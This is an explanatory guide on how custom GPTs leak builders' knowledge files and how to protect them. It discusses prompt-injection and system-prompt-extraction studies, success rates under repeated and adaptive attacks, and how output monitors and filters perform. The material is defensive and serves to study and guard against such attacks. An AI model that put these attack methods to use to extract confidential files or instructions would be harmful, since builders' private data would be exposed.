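Builders' reports suggest that the 2024 rates may no longer describe custom GPTs. In the forum thread *Chat-only users can open/copy Custom GPT Knowledge files in the file panel*, a builder who sold access to an assistant reports that its knowledge files had begun to appear in a panel beside the chat, where people with chat-only permission could open and copy them. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if the report is accurate, whole files could leak without code or a download link.

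*Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts* reports a failure that would instead close the copying route. If both reports are true of all custom GPTs, a repeat of the 2024 test would find few files leaving through the sandbox, but users could read the same files in the panel.

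## Why telling the chatbot to refuse is not enough

In the 2024 download test, six custom GPTs withheld their original files because their builders had told them not to disclose anything. The owner of the coffee-machine shop could likewise add a line to her assistant's instructions forbidding it to share the price list. This would make a leak less likely, but it would not protect the file the way a permission does.

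### What the model does with an instruction

The server that guards the original price list never reads the conversation, so nothing the customer writes can change its decision.

The model receives the owner's instructions, the customer's messages and passages from files as one sequence of tokens, with labels marking where each part came from. It has to interpret the owner's instruction, judge whether the customer's request conflicts with it, and decide which takes priority. Models learn to rank instructions in training, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes this ranking as "not an architectural guarantee".

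The intended ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, the company's own instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then the user's, then text returned by tools. The shop's owner is roughly in the developer's place. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, defines the rule exactly. *B* starts as the set of all replies the model could give. At each rank, from the top down, *C* is the set of replies that rank's instructions allow. If *B* and *C* overlap, *B* shrinks to the overlap, *B* ∩ *C*. If they don't, *B* stays the same and the model ignores that rank's instructions.

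The owner's instruction forbids the model to hand over the price list. The instruction still allows a quote for ten machines, so the model should prepare one when a customer asks, but the model should ignore a request for the whole list.

An instruction to refuse is less dependable than a permission because no ordinary software determines which requests it covers. Training makes the model more likely to follow the instruction, but the model can still misjudge a request. Some requests are also hard to judge. For example, a café chain might ask for a table comparing every machine in the catalogue. The chatbot's owner would be glad to provide one, but the program that builds it could easily include a column she wants to keep private.

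### The argument and where it can fail

The case against relying on an instruction runs as follows:

1. Code in the sandbox must read the price list to be useful.
2. Code that can read a file can write its contents to another file.
3. The platform lets the customer download what the code writes.
4. Only the model's judgement therefore stands between the customer and a copy.
5. That judgement sometimes fails.
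6. A customer who meets a refusal can try again.

Some assistants, such as one that only answers questions about opening hours, do not need code to read their files, so their builders can switch code execution off. The shop's owner could also upload less. If she replaced the supplier's cost and the lowest acceptable price with a table of quantity discounts, a customer who copied the file would learn only terms the assistant would offer anyway. That would not work if she wanted the assistant to negotiate.

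The 2024 download test confirmed that code that can read a file can also write its contents elsewhere. The platform could block programs from creating files, but then the assistant couldn't produce a quote.

The claim about downloads rests on that 2024 test. If OpenAI has since changed how it treats copies, the argument no longer applies to custom GPTs, but it would still apply to any product that puts a builder's files in a sandbox and lets users download any file produced there.

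A platform can also run a second model that checks each reply before the customer sees it. Guo and colleagues found that such a monitor reduced the number of successful attacks. The monitor can still misjudge a reply, but an attacker then has to get past both models.

### Refusal instructions in custom GPTs

In an early test in 2023, Yu and colleagues built two GPTs, one with Code Interpreter and one without, uploaded a text file to each and instructed both never to give it out. Four of the researchers, all experienced in attacking language models, then had up to ten tries each to extract the files.

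All four testers obtained the file's contents from both GPTs. They needed a total of 13 tries with Code Interpreter on and 19 with it off, so about one try in four succeeded. With only four testers, the difference between 13 and 19 is too small to mean much. As in the larger survey, testers could succeed without downloading the file.

Their paper claims that the experts got past the instructions "in all the cases", but its own results contradict this. The experts also tried to extract the builders' instructions from a separate pair of GPTs, and three of the four experts failed in ten tries when Code Interpreter was off. Even in 2023, a refusal instruction could hold off experts for a while.

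Shen and colleagues tested whether a defence that works in one assistant also works in another. They took three defences from GPTs that had refused to release files in the download test and put each into four new assistants. Three of the four also had a job description from a public collection, such as web developer or Socratic questioner, and the fourth had only the defence. All twelve assistants had the same four documents, which a language model had written for the test.

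| Defence | With job A | With job B | With job C | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long set of confidentiality rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal to discuss how the assistant works | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Short ban on copying and downloading files | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of the four files that leaked. The long set of rules protected every file when it was the only instruction, but none when the assistant was also given a job. The instruction to refuse to discuss how the assistant works protected the files only when combined with job A. That was also the only job with which the short ban let a file leak.

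Like the short ban, the long set of rules forbids making the files available for download, but three of the four assistants given those rules leaked everything. This weakens Shen and colleagues' suggestion that clear and explicit wording works best, which they base on the short ban's mention of downloading and copying.

The test is too small to rank the defences. It involved 48 files, but the four files in each assistant nearly always leaked together or not at all, so it is closer to twelve observations than 48. Seven of the twelve assistants leaked something. If the defences were equally good and those seven leaks had fallen at random, there would be about a 45% chance of one of the three defences having a leak in at most one assistant, so the short ban may only have been lucky. Shen and colleagues do not report repeating the test, so they can't separate a lasting difference from the ordinary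 variation in a model's replies.

The results show that defences are unstable, since the same words protected every file in one assistant and none in another. If the job descriptions caused the difference, the owner's line might stop working when she edits an unrelated part of her instructions, and if chance caused it, the line might stop working without any edit.

The largest test of such wording involved instructions rather than files. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tried to extract the builders' instructions from 10,000 custom GPTs, 2,157 of which had been told to keep them confidential. Simple requests extracted the instructions from 77.5% of these. More elaborate attempts worked on most of the others, and 2.5% revealed nothing. Longer defensive statements tended to work better.

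The published totals also imply that simple requests worked on all 7,843 GPTs without a defensive statement. Telling the model to refuse therefore seems to have stopped simple requests in more than a fifth of the GPTs that had such a statement. This comparison somewhat overstates the statements' effect, because Wei and Xue could read a defensive statement only in instructions they had recovered. They must have counted the roughly 50 GPTs that revealed nothing as defended just because they refused.

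### What repeated tries add up to

Suppose the owner's instruction to refuse fails 2% of the time when a customer asks for a copy of the files. If each try has the same chance of success regardless of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. With *p* at 2%, the chance after 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. It passes 50% at 35 tries and 95% at 149.

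The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable failure rate for requests to copy files. The experts who tested Yu's GPTs succeeded far more often. But the calculation shows why a defence that nearly always works can be a poor way to protect a secret, since a single failed refusal is enough for a customer to get the file.

It also limits what the owner can learn from testing her assistant. If she asked for the file 50 times and got 50 refusals, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, because an assistant that failed that often would pass her test about one time in twenty. She would need 149 refusals in a row to be equally confident that the rate was below 2%.

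Real tries are not independent, because some assistants are probably much weaker than others. Whenever failure rates differ between assistants, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many will leak. Suppose that one assistant in ten fails 20% of the time and the other nine never fail. The average failure rate is still 2%, but after 50 tries nearly all the weak assistants will have leaked and none of the others, so the total is about 10% instead of 64%. This is little comfort to an owner who does not know which kind of assistant she has.

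People also learn from refusals and change their approach, so later tries are more likely to succeed. Only measurement can show which effect is stronger.

Some of the best measurements come from tests of prompt injection, in which someone supplies text meant to make a model depart from its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides the text in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

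In a test closer to the shop's problem, Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers in the United States to make models break higher-ranking instructions, such as an order to keep a PIN secret. The workers' education ranged from a high-school diploma to a doctorate. They could revise their attempts as often as they liked. For each kind of task, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. They attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version the researchers had trained to follow the hierarchy more reliably, and that trained version with a monitor.

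| Model under attack | Success per try | Number of tries | Total predicted by the formula | Total measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.5% | 33 on average | 39% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini, further trained | 0.4% | 52 on average | 19% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini, further trained, with monitor | 0.2% | 43 on average | 8% | 7.1% |

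The formula overstates the total in every row, most of all for 100 tries, but repetition still made a large difference. Workers who succeeded on 1.5% of their tries against GPT-5-Mini completed more than a third of their tasks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that worked less than 5% of the time succeeded within 100 tries in 63% of cases. For the shop, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds, given a 2% failure rate, is probably somewhat below 64% but far above 2%.

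### Better models

Models have become much better at keeping to their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its new flagship model scored 99.99% on tests in which users try to override higher-ranking instructions. If the model failed to protect a price list once in 10,000 tries, a customer who tried 50 times would have about a 0.5% chance of getting it, and would need roughly 6,900 tries for an even chance. At that rate, a refusal instruction would deter nearly everyone.

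The score may not carry over to the shop. OpenAI wrote the tests and used its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model and to test it, so the model had practised against similar attacks. The score also covers conflicts between instructions in general, not how often the model copies a builder's file into a download. When OpenAI tests whether users can coax harmful help out of its models over many turns, it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget, and a price list needs the same standard.

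The failure rate also depends on the setting. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini, before the extra training, on conflicts between a user's message and a developer's instructions. It followed the developer's instructions 98% of the time on one test of password-keeping and 76% on another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, without additional safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. A score from one setting therefore doesn't show how well a chatbot will protect a price list stored in its sandbox.

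Improvement is also uneven across models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol they succeeded 20.0% of the time, barely down from 20.8% against its predecessor. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

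Attacks adapted to a defence succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Tailored attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences relied on how the text given to the model was worded or arranged. Against these two, attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while tailored attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers gave the attacker large resources that a shop's customer would lack, but people in an online contest with over 500 entrants also beat both of these defences, hundreds of times in total.

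Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show that a defence can seem sound for a long time before it fails. They put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker make ten tries per round, learning from each round. Every defence they added kept the secrets at least partly safe for 25 rounds. A rule never to reveal credentials failed almost completely in round 49, after nearly 500 tries. Telling the model which instructions took priority worked until round 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt worked until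 round 277. In each case the leak jumped from almost nothing to nearly everything in one round, without warning.

In 15,000 tries, the only defence that never leaked was ordinary software that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. The study's results call for some caution, because several of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences, and the main tests used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. Short secrets are also easier for software to recognise than the contents of a spreadsheet.

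Serpa and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, including cheap and little-known ones. They gave each of 363 models a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a person then tried to obtain the code and succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. Of the rest, the researchers discarded 17 and still had 50 pending. One disclosure was enough to count, so the 82% is the share of models that revealed the code at least once, not the failure rate per attempt. Results might also differ for a price list marked "supplier's cost", which a model might guard more carefully than a random code because it looks commercially sensitive, or less carefully because the assistant uses it all day. Still, most models on the market can apparently be persuaded to disobey a plain order to keep a secret, so a builder who does not know which model will run the assistant should not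 count on a score like Astra's.

### Limits and bans

A platform can limit how often people try, which helps most when the model is already reliable. Shen and colleagues faced a limit of 40 prompts every three hours in 2024. At a failure rate of 2%, that limit offers little protection. A customer would have about a 55% chance of succeeding within the first 40 tries, if the tries are independent, and could make 50 tries in a little over three hours. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the 6,900 tries needed for an even chance would take about three weeks.

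A ban depends on someone noticing the customer's attempts to get the file. The shop's owner can't read her customers' conversations, so only OpenAI could detect these attempts, and it would have to tell them apart from honest questions about prices. A ban also doesn't recover a file the customer has already downloaded.

Neither measure addresses the risk to a popular assistant with many curious users. If 100 customers each asked once for a copy and the model failed to refuse 2% of the time, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them got it, again assuming independent tries. None of them would come near a rate limit or do anything that looked like an attack.

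### What instructions are good for

Most customers are not trying to steal anything. If a café owner asks for "the full price list" out of convenience, a helpful assistant with no instruction to refuse might attach the file, but the owner will probably accept a polite refusal. Wei and Xue's figures suggest that an instruction to refuse stops some of these simple requests, and a better model should stop more of them.

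An instruction is also useful because the model can't reliably infer from the file whether users are meant to get a copy, as they are with the Word template. The owner should therefore specify both what customers may have (the advertised price and a finished quote) and what they may not.

Stating what is permitted matters because models can also refuse too much. Guo and colleagues trained one version of their model without the examples that penalised needless refusals. It scored an average of 0.831 on harmless requests, compared with 0.950 for the version trained with them. A shop assistant with the same fault would refuse to help customers who only wanted a quote.

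Combining several instructions or filters can also make a leak smaller. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the software check on replies, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret. An owner who has to keep the price list in the assistant therefore benefits somewhat from each added layer. If she could not accept a file leaking, it is safer not to upload it, as Yu and colleagues advised in 2023.

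## What switching off code execution prevents, and what it leaves exposed

The owner of the coffee-machine shop can remove the sandbox from her assistant by switching off Code Interpreter & Data Analysis in its settings. In the 2024 download test, none of the 154 custom GPTs with this tool off released an original file, regardless of its instructions.

### Why the setting works

Unlike an instruction not to copy the price list, switching off code execution removes the means of copying it. Without a sandbox, no program can read the list and write a derived file, so the platform has no file to offer through a download link. The model can still write something that looks like a link, but clicking it fetches nothing.

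The setting also covers requests that the owner did not foresee. If her instructions forbid "copying", the model has to decide whether that includes translating the list or writing a quote that covers every machine. Without code, the assistant can't make any of these files. The setting is a permission because OpenAI's software enforces it and customers can't change it. Like the sharing levels, it applies to the whole assistant, so she can't allow the tool for quotes and block it for the price list.

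Switching off code execution takes effect for customers only when the builder selects "Update", because OpenAI saves changes as a draft until then. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a custom GPT that has been moved to a plugin becomes read-only but stays usable until its retirement date. An owner who migrates before switching off code execution would therefore leave her customers with an assistant that can still run code, and she could no longer change the setting.

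### What the builder gives up

Without code execution, the model has to do the shop's arithmetic itself. It will probably get ten identical machines at 8% off right, but a quote that mixes six kinds of machine, two discounts and a delivery charge leaves more room for error. The owner could do much of the arithmetic in advance and upload a table of finished prices. For 400 machines in four quantity bands, the table would have 1,600 entries, and the model would only have to find the right ones and add them up.

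Switching off code execution also stops a chatbot from producing finished documents. A café owner would get her quote as text in the chat and have to paste it into an email. Some assistants exist only to produce a file, so the builder's assistant that fills in a Word template could no longer do its job. Levels.fyi's assistant could not have drawn its charts from the salary data.

Other builders may lose nothing by switching off code execution. For example, an assistant that answers questions from a PDF handbook needs only retrieval. A builder can check by switching the tool off in the draft and trying a few dozen typical questions in Preview, the editor's test window, before customers see the change.

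Switching off code execution also stops the chatbot from using some file types, and spreadsheets are likely to be the most affected. The shop's owner would probably have to convert her price list to a PDF or a text file, both of which retrieval handles well.

### What retrieval can still give away

A custom GPT has settings for web search, image generation, apps, Code Interpreter and canvas (an editor for longer documents), but none for retrieval, so a builder can't attach a file without letting the model search it. Under the rule OpenAI published for ChatGPT Enterprise, a 30,000-token price list uploaded with a 200,000-token catalogue goes into the context window almost whole.

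The model would have to write out such a list token by token, which is slow and error-prone. But a competitor may not want the whole list. The lowest acceptable prices of three popular machines fit in one sentence, and only the model's judgement stops it from writing them.

The customer's browser may receive far more than the answer shows. Shen and colleagues recorded background messages that carried text from 55.3% of the files. The exposed files included 102 of 176 JSON files (a common format for structured data) and 25 of 36 PowerPoint presentations in the current format, as well as the Word, text and PDF files counted earlier.

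The size limit, under which the smallest files went first, can't fully explain which files leaked. Markdown files and Python programs are usually short, yet only 22 of 255 Markdown files and 2 of 37 Python programs leaked. Some leaks were also partial. One message that the researchers reproduce contained about 40 kilobytes of text, roughly a tenth of a 110,102-token book. That book was the largest of the three files in its GPT, so the software seems to have sent part of a large file instead of leaving it out.

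Spreadsheets did not show up in these leaks, but that is weak reassurance because the published totals leave room for only about 130 files of all other types combined. If spreadsheets really were safe, a shop owner who turned off the sandbox and converted her list to text would be moving it into a format that leaked through retrieval. Her customers would lose the formulas and layout, but a competitor could use the list without them.

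No later study appears to have checked whether OpenAI still sends this text to the browser. If it has stopped, a customer without the sandbox can get only what the model writes.

### Citations that open the file

Customers might also be able to open a file through its citation, without the model running code or writing out any of the contents. *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a July 2026 post by a builder whose files held proprietary data for a commercial assistant, describes opening a whole file by tapping its citation in the iPhone app. The builder had tried this only from the account that owned the assistant.

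If the app does the same for customers, switching off Code Interpreter won't help, because the app opens the stored file and doesn't need a copy. The builder's report that chat-only users could open knowledge files in a side panel is also unconfirmed, but if it is true, switching off Code Interpreter won't prevent that either.

The shop's owner can test this on her own assistant in a few minutes. She can attach a dummy file, open the assistant on a phone and a computer from an account with chat access only, and see whether the file opens. She could also tell the assistant not to cite its files, but that instruction would have the same weaknesses as any other.

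### File names and padding

Shen and colleagues suggest replacing file names with random strings. A customer who sees "k7f2q.pdf" learns nothing about supplier costs from the name, but the browser would still receive the number, type and size of the files. Random names also make citations useless to honest customers. A generic name such as "reference-2.pdf" hides nearly as much and is easier for the owner to manage. Neither kind of name protects the contents.

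To protect the files' contents, Shen and colleagues propose that the builder also upload several files of random characters, about 100,000 tokens in all. If the software takes the smallest files first, this padding uses up the limit and keeps the real files out of the background messages. The search should still find useful passages, because no customer's question resembles random characters. Shen and colleagues base the idea on the pattern they observed and report no test of it.

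They advise uploading the padding before the real files, but they also say that the order depends on size, not upload time, so each padding file must be smaller than the file it is meant to shield. A custom GPT holds at most 20 files. If the shop's catalogue and price list take two places, the 18 padding files need about 5,560 tokens each to reach 100,000. Any real file shorter than that (about nine pages) would still go in ahead of the padding.

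OpenAI's published two-step rule gives a different result. The even split in the first step now gives each of the 20 files only 2,750 tokens, and the second step again favours the larger files:

| File | Size in tokens | Share included without padding | Share included with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 200,000 | 41% | 21% |
| Price list | 30,000 | 94% | 27% |
| 18 padding files | 100,000 in all | – | 60% |

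Padding would keep out most of the price list, but the equivalent of more than 100 of its 400 rows would remain. The useful share of the catalogue would fall by half, and random characters would fill more than half of the space. A builder also could not tell if the rule changed.

Even if padding worked perfectly, search would still have to retrieve a machine's price when a customer asked for it. Padding can reduce the background text sent to the model, but it can't withhold a passage the model needs to answer. It also does nothing when the sandbox is on, because code can open any of the files.

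### Removing the sensitive columns

Redaction means removing confidential material from a file before uploading it. It works against every route described so far, and any that nobody has found yet, because customers can't obtain data that isn't in the file. It is also the only measure that keeps a file in the assistant and lets the owner check the result by opening the file.

The owner has to delete the columns rather than hide them, since code and text extraction may still read hidden columns. Exporting the permitted columns to a new file is safer than editing the old one, which may contain comments or other sheets.

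People can still work out the deleted columns from the ones that remain. Suppose a machine has an advertised price of £2,000 and costs the shop £1,400, and the owner never sells for less than 15% above cost, which is £1,610. If she replaces the secret columns with a maximum discount for each machine, the discount for this one is 19.5%. A customer can use it to work out the £1,610 minimum price, and a competitor who guesses the 15% rule can work out the £1,400 cost.

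Discount bands that apply to every machine reveal much less. With 5% off five machines and 8% off ten, the customer learns only that the shop can afford to sell the £2,000 machine for £1,840. But these bands are less flexible. An 8% discount on a grinder advertised at £300 would bring it down to £276, below its £285 floor. The owner must either lower the discount for every machine or exclude the grinder, and excluding it hints at its thin margin.

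### Splitting one assistant into two

The owner might instead build two assistants. One, for customers, could have the sandbox on and hold only the advertised prices and discount bands. The other could hold the full list, with OpenAI's sharing permissions limiting access to her staff.

Splitting the assistants by tool gives weaker protection. If customers could use both assistants, and the one with the full list had no sandbox, they couldn't download the list but could still see its contents through retrieval. The web version of ChatGPT also lets people bring another GPT into a conversation while keeping the current context, so the assistant with the sandbox could have access to passages already retrieved. Each assistant should therefore hold only what its own users may see.

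Files may once have passed directly from one GPT to another. In *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*, a thread nynnelucca started on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that a GPT could reach another's files when both had Code Interpreter on, and recommended switching it off in at least one. Another user tried this with a GPT from a different builder and could not reproduce it. The report is consistent with the shared sandbox that Embrace The Red described, which OpenAI addressed in May 2024, so the fault may be gone.

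Many builders can no longer split an assistant by creating a second GPT. OpenAI has stopped people with personal accounts from creating new GPTs, and it ended creation for affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026. These builders would need to use a spare GPT they already have or build the second assistant as a plugin.

### A server that returns only answers

A reply in the thread about citations advises builders to treat everything a custom GPT can read as public, and to deliver the final result through an API, which lets programs exchange requests and answers. The shop would keep its price list on its own server. The assistant would send the model number and quantity, and the server would calculate the discount and return one price. In a custom GPT, the builder sets this up as an action.

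This lets the owner turn code execution back on with little risk. Code can use the prices the server returned to lay out the quote as a finished document, and the supplier's cost is never in the sandbox. An ordinary program controls what information leaves the shop, and the customer's messages can't change that program. This is close to the separation Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler, because the assistant no longer has the owner's permission to read the list.

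The server's answers can still leak information if the owner designs them badly. Suppose customers can make offers and the server accepts or rejects them. Each reply can halve the range in which the minimum price lies, so 11 replies are enough to find it to the pound for a £2,000 machine, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. If the server allowed three offers per customer, someone who knew that the minimum price was between £1,400 and £2,000 could narrow it only to a £75 range. A customer with several accounts could narrow it further.

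The server can at least record every request, so the owner could see one account asking about all 400 machines, whereas she has no such record of conversations.

She would have to pay for the server, keep it secure and, if the assistant is public, publish a privacy policy. Customers may have to approve each request before ChatGPT sends it. She may also have to rebuild the connection later. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) reports that builders who move to plugins will often have to recreate custom actions as supported connectors or as servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools.

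OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes an MCP server as a way to expose "a controlled set of tools". The server's builder defines what the model may send, what comes back and who may use each tool. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* also lists hosting through ChatGPT Sites as an option on any plan, so a small shop wouldn't need to run its own machine. Plugin users also need access to the Site, so the owner would have to make sure that viewers couldn't open the list there.

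### Choosing tools and data for the shop

The owner can now decide task by task, asking which tool each one needs and which data that tool must see.

| Task | Tool needed | Data the tool must see |
|---|---|---|
| Giving opening hours and delivery terms | None | A few lines in the instructions |
| Answering questions about machines | Retrieval | Catalogue |
| Quoting standard discounts in the chat | Retrieval | Advertised prices and discount bands |
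| Preparing a quote as a document | Code sandbox | Advertised prices and discount bands, or prices from the server |
| Negotiating | Server | Lowest acceptable prices, on the server only |
| Checking profit margins | Code sandbox, staff only | Full price list |

Only negotiating and checking margins require the confidential columns, and neither requires them to be in an assistant that customers can use. If the shop doesn't negotiate through the chatbot, the owner can upload the list without those columns and leave the sandbox on. At worst, a download would then reveal prices the shop offers anyway. If the shop does negotiate through the chatbot, she needs the server. If she can't redact the list or run a server, she should either switch the sandbox off, accepting that passages may still leak, or keep the list out of the assistant.

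Owners may not be able to switch off code execution after the move to plugins. A custom GPT's creator chooses its tools, whereas a plugin's skills, which are folders of instructions and reference files, use the tools the model already has. Neither of OpenAI's pages on plugins describes a setting that lets a plugin's creator turn off code execution for the people who install it. An owner who had relied on switching it off could lose that protection if she moved her full price list into a skill, but a redacted list would be as safe as before.

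## What the platform can enforce: separate storage, checks on outgoing files and labels that follow the data

The owner of the coffee-machine shop can switch off code execution, delete columns from her price list or move the list to her own server. OpenAI has more options, because it stores the list, runs the sandbox and sends the finished file to the customer. A rule at any of these points would protect even builders who have never heard of the problem, but it would also limit assistants that use their files as intended.

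### Keeping the files out of the sandbox

The surest safeguard is to keep knowledge files in the database, where retrieval can search them, and never load them into the sandbox. Code running in the sandbox then can't copy the files, whatever the customer asks for and however the model responds.

Separate storage might need little new engineering. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found that knowledge files entered the sandbox only when a GPT started to run code. At that point, the platform could leave out any file the builder had marked as search-only.

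The shop's assistant could still prepare a quote. Retrieval would put the relevant rows in the context window, and the model would type ten prices into a program that produces the document. The sandbox would hold only those prices. The model might mistype one, which can't happen when a program reads the spreadsheet directly.

Tasks that need every row would be affected more. Levels.fyi's assistant drew charts from a whole spreadsheet of salaries, and a model can't retype all that data for every chart. The assistant that fills in a Word template would lose the template's layout, because retrieval works on extracted text. The platform could avoid this by letting the builder mark each file as searchable, open to code or free to download. The same assistant could then use the template and the price list under different rules.

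Separate storage would not stop passages from leaking through retrieval, as they did in 2024. Shen and colleagues recommend that OpenAI redesign the interface so that its servers remove unrelated data before sending a response, instead of relying on the browser to hide it. Even then, the model could repeat a supplier's cost in its answer or write it into a program.

Custom GPTs do not offer a search-only option for individual files. The closest alternative is to turn off Code Interpreter, which removes the sandbox altogether.

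### Running code without returning files

The platform could instead leave the files in the sandbox and remove the download link. Programs would still run, and the customer would see the results in the chat as text or pictures. This would have suited Levels.fyi, which wanted its users to get a chart and not the spreadsheet behind it.

In the 2024 test, six GPTs had a general download error that accidentally worked like this rule, and none of them released an original file.

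Under this rule, as with code execution switched off, the café owner would have to copy the quote out of the chat, and assistants that exist to produce documents would stop working. But the rule is better for the shop than switching off code execution, because a program would still do the arithmetic.

Without a download link, the chatbot can still reveal a lot of data in its replies. The price list has 400 rows, so the supplier's costs alone, at four digits and a space each, take up about 2,000 characters. Many ordinary answers are at least that long, so a limit low enough to block the costs would also cut off legitimate replies. The chatbot could also show the table in an image. Removing the link therefore stops users from downloading the file, but whether passages from it leak still depends on the model's judgement.

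Custom GPTs have no setting for this either. A builder who switches on Code Interpreter gets both the programs and the download links.

### Comparing outgoing files with the uploads

A platform that wants to keep delivering documents can inspect each file before sending it. The simplest inspection uses a hash, a short code calculated from all the bytes in a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, different files practically never do. The platform would store the hash of every knowledge file, calculate the hash of every file a user tries to download, and refuse to send any file whose hash matches a stored one.

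This check would have stopped the exact copies that Shen and colleagues downloaded, and it would rarely block a quote. Since those copies got through, custom GPTs in 2024 evidently did not apply it to files made by code.

Matching hashes only detects identical copies of a file. If a program saves the spreadsheet as plain text, every price stays the same but the hash changes. Even saving a workbook again can change the hash, because the file may record the time of the last save.

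Software can get around this by comparing contents. It extracts the values from both files and calculates the share of uploaded values that also appear in the download, |*U* ∩ *D*| / |*U*|, where *U* is the set of values in the uploaded file and *D* the set in the outgoing one. The price list has four values in each row (the machine's name, its advertised price, the supplier's cost and the lowest acceptable price), which makes 1,600 values if all of them are different.

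| Outgoing file | Values shared with the price list | Overlap | May the customer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote showing the names and advertised prices of ten machines | 20 | 1.25% | Yes |
| Names and supplier's costs of ten machines | 20 | 1.25% | No |
| Names and advertised prices of all machines | 800 | 50% | Yes |
| Names and supplier's costs of all machines | 800 | 50% | No |
| Whole price list in another format | 1,600 | 100% | No |

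The score measures how much of the list has left, regardless of which part, so no cut-off separates the permitted files from the others. If the owner had identified the two confidential columns, the platform could compare outgoing files with only those. The quote would then score zero unless one of its figures happened to equal another machine's cost, which is quite likely with round prices.

Changing the values defeats the comparison as well. A customer in Dublin might reasonably want a quote in euros, but converting the cost column the same way would leave the software no numbers to match. The check would also wrongly block the Word template, because a filled-in form contains nearly all the text of the original.

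A language model can recognise information that has changed form. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use one this way in FLOWSEAL, a system that protects a personal assistant holding one person's private records. The adversary is somebody else who asks the assistant for them, as in the shop. Software outside the assistant's model intercepts every attempt to write or share something and, where necessary, has a separate model call compare the protected records with the proposed output. That call does not include the conversation, so the adversary can't use it to influence the comparison.

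Shim and colleagues first tested a defence that relied on strict written instructions telling the assistant to check identities and obtain consent. With these instructions, the assistant leaked 1.9–3.0% of protected items under the attacks the designers had prepared for, but 43.8–75.6% under three new ones. FLOWSEAL kept leaks between 0 and 3.3% in all the tests. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL, compared with 75.9% with the best of five prompt-based defences.

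The results are promising for platforms, but the shop's case is harder. Shim and colleagues left out prompt injection and assumed that the assistant's tools do only what they are supposed to. A sandbox runs whatever program the model writes, so a customer has more ways to change the data before the comparison. A leak rate of 3.3% per item would also be too high if the item were the whole price list.

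### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control tracks where data came from, so the platform doesn't have to work out the origin of a finished file's contents by comparison. Software labels data at its source and passes the label on to everything made from that data, whatever its format. If a price list spreadsheet were converted to text, or its prices to euros, the new file would keep the original's label.

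*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that lists who may read the data. Anything made from two sources is open only to people who may read both. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

The same rule blocks too much in the shop. Only the owner and her staff can read the price list, and only the customer can read the customer's messages, because builders can't read conversations. A quote made from both is open to {owner, staff} ∩ {customer}, which is nobody. The label correctly blocks a copy of the price list, but it also keeps the quote from the customer who asked for it.

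Labeling smaller units of data helps, and FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, can label each field separately. The shop's owner could open the names and advertised prices to everyone and restrict the costs and lowest acceptable prices to herself and her staff. A quote at the standard discount would use only the open columns, so the customer could download it. A quote that the assistant had negotiated against the lowest acceptable price would still inherit the stricter label.

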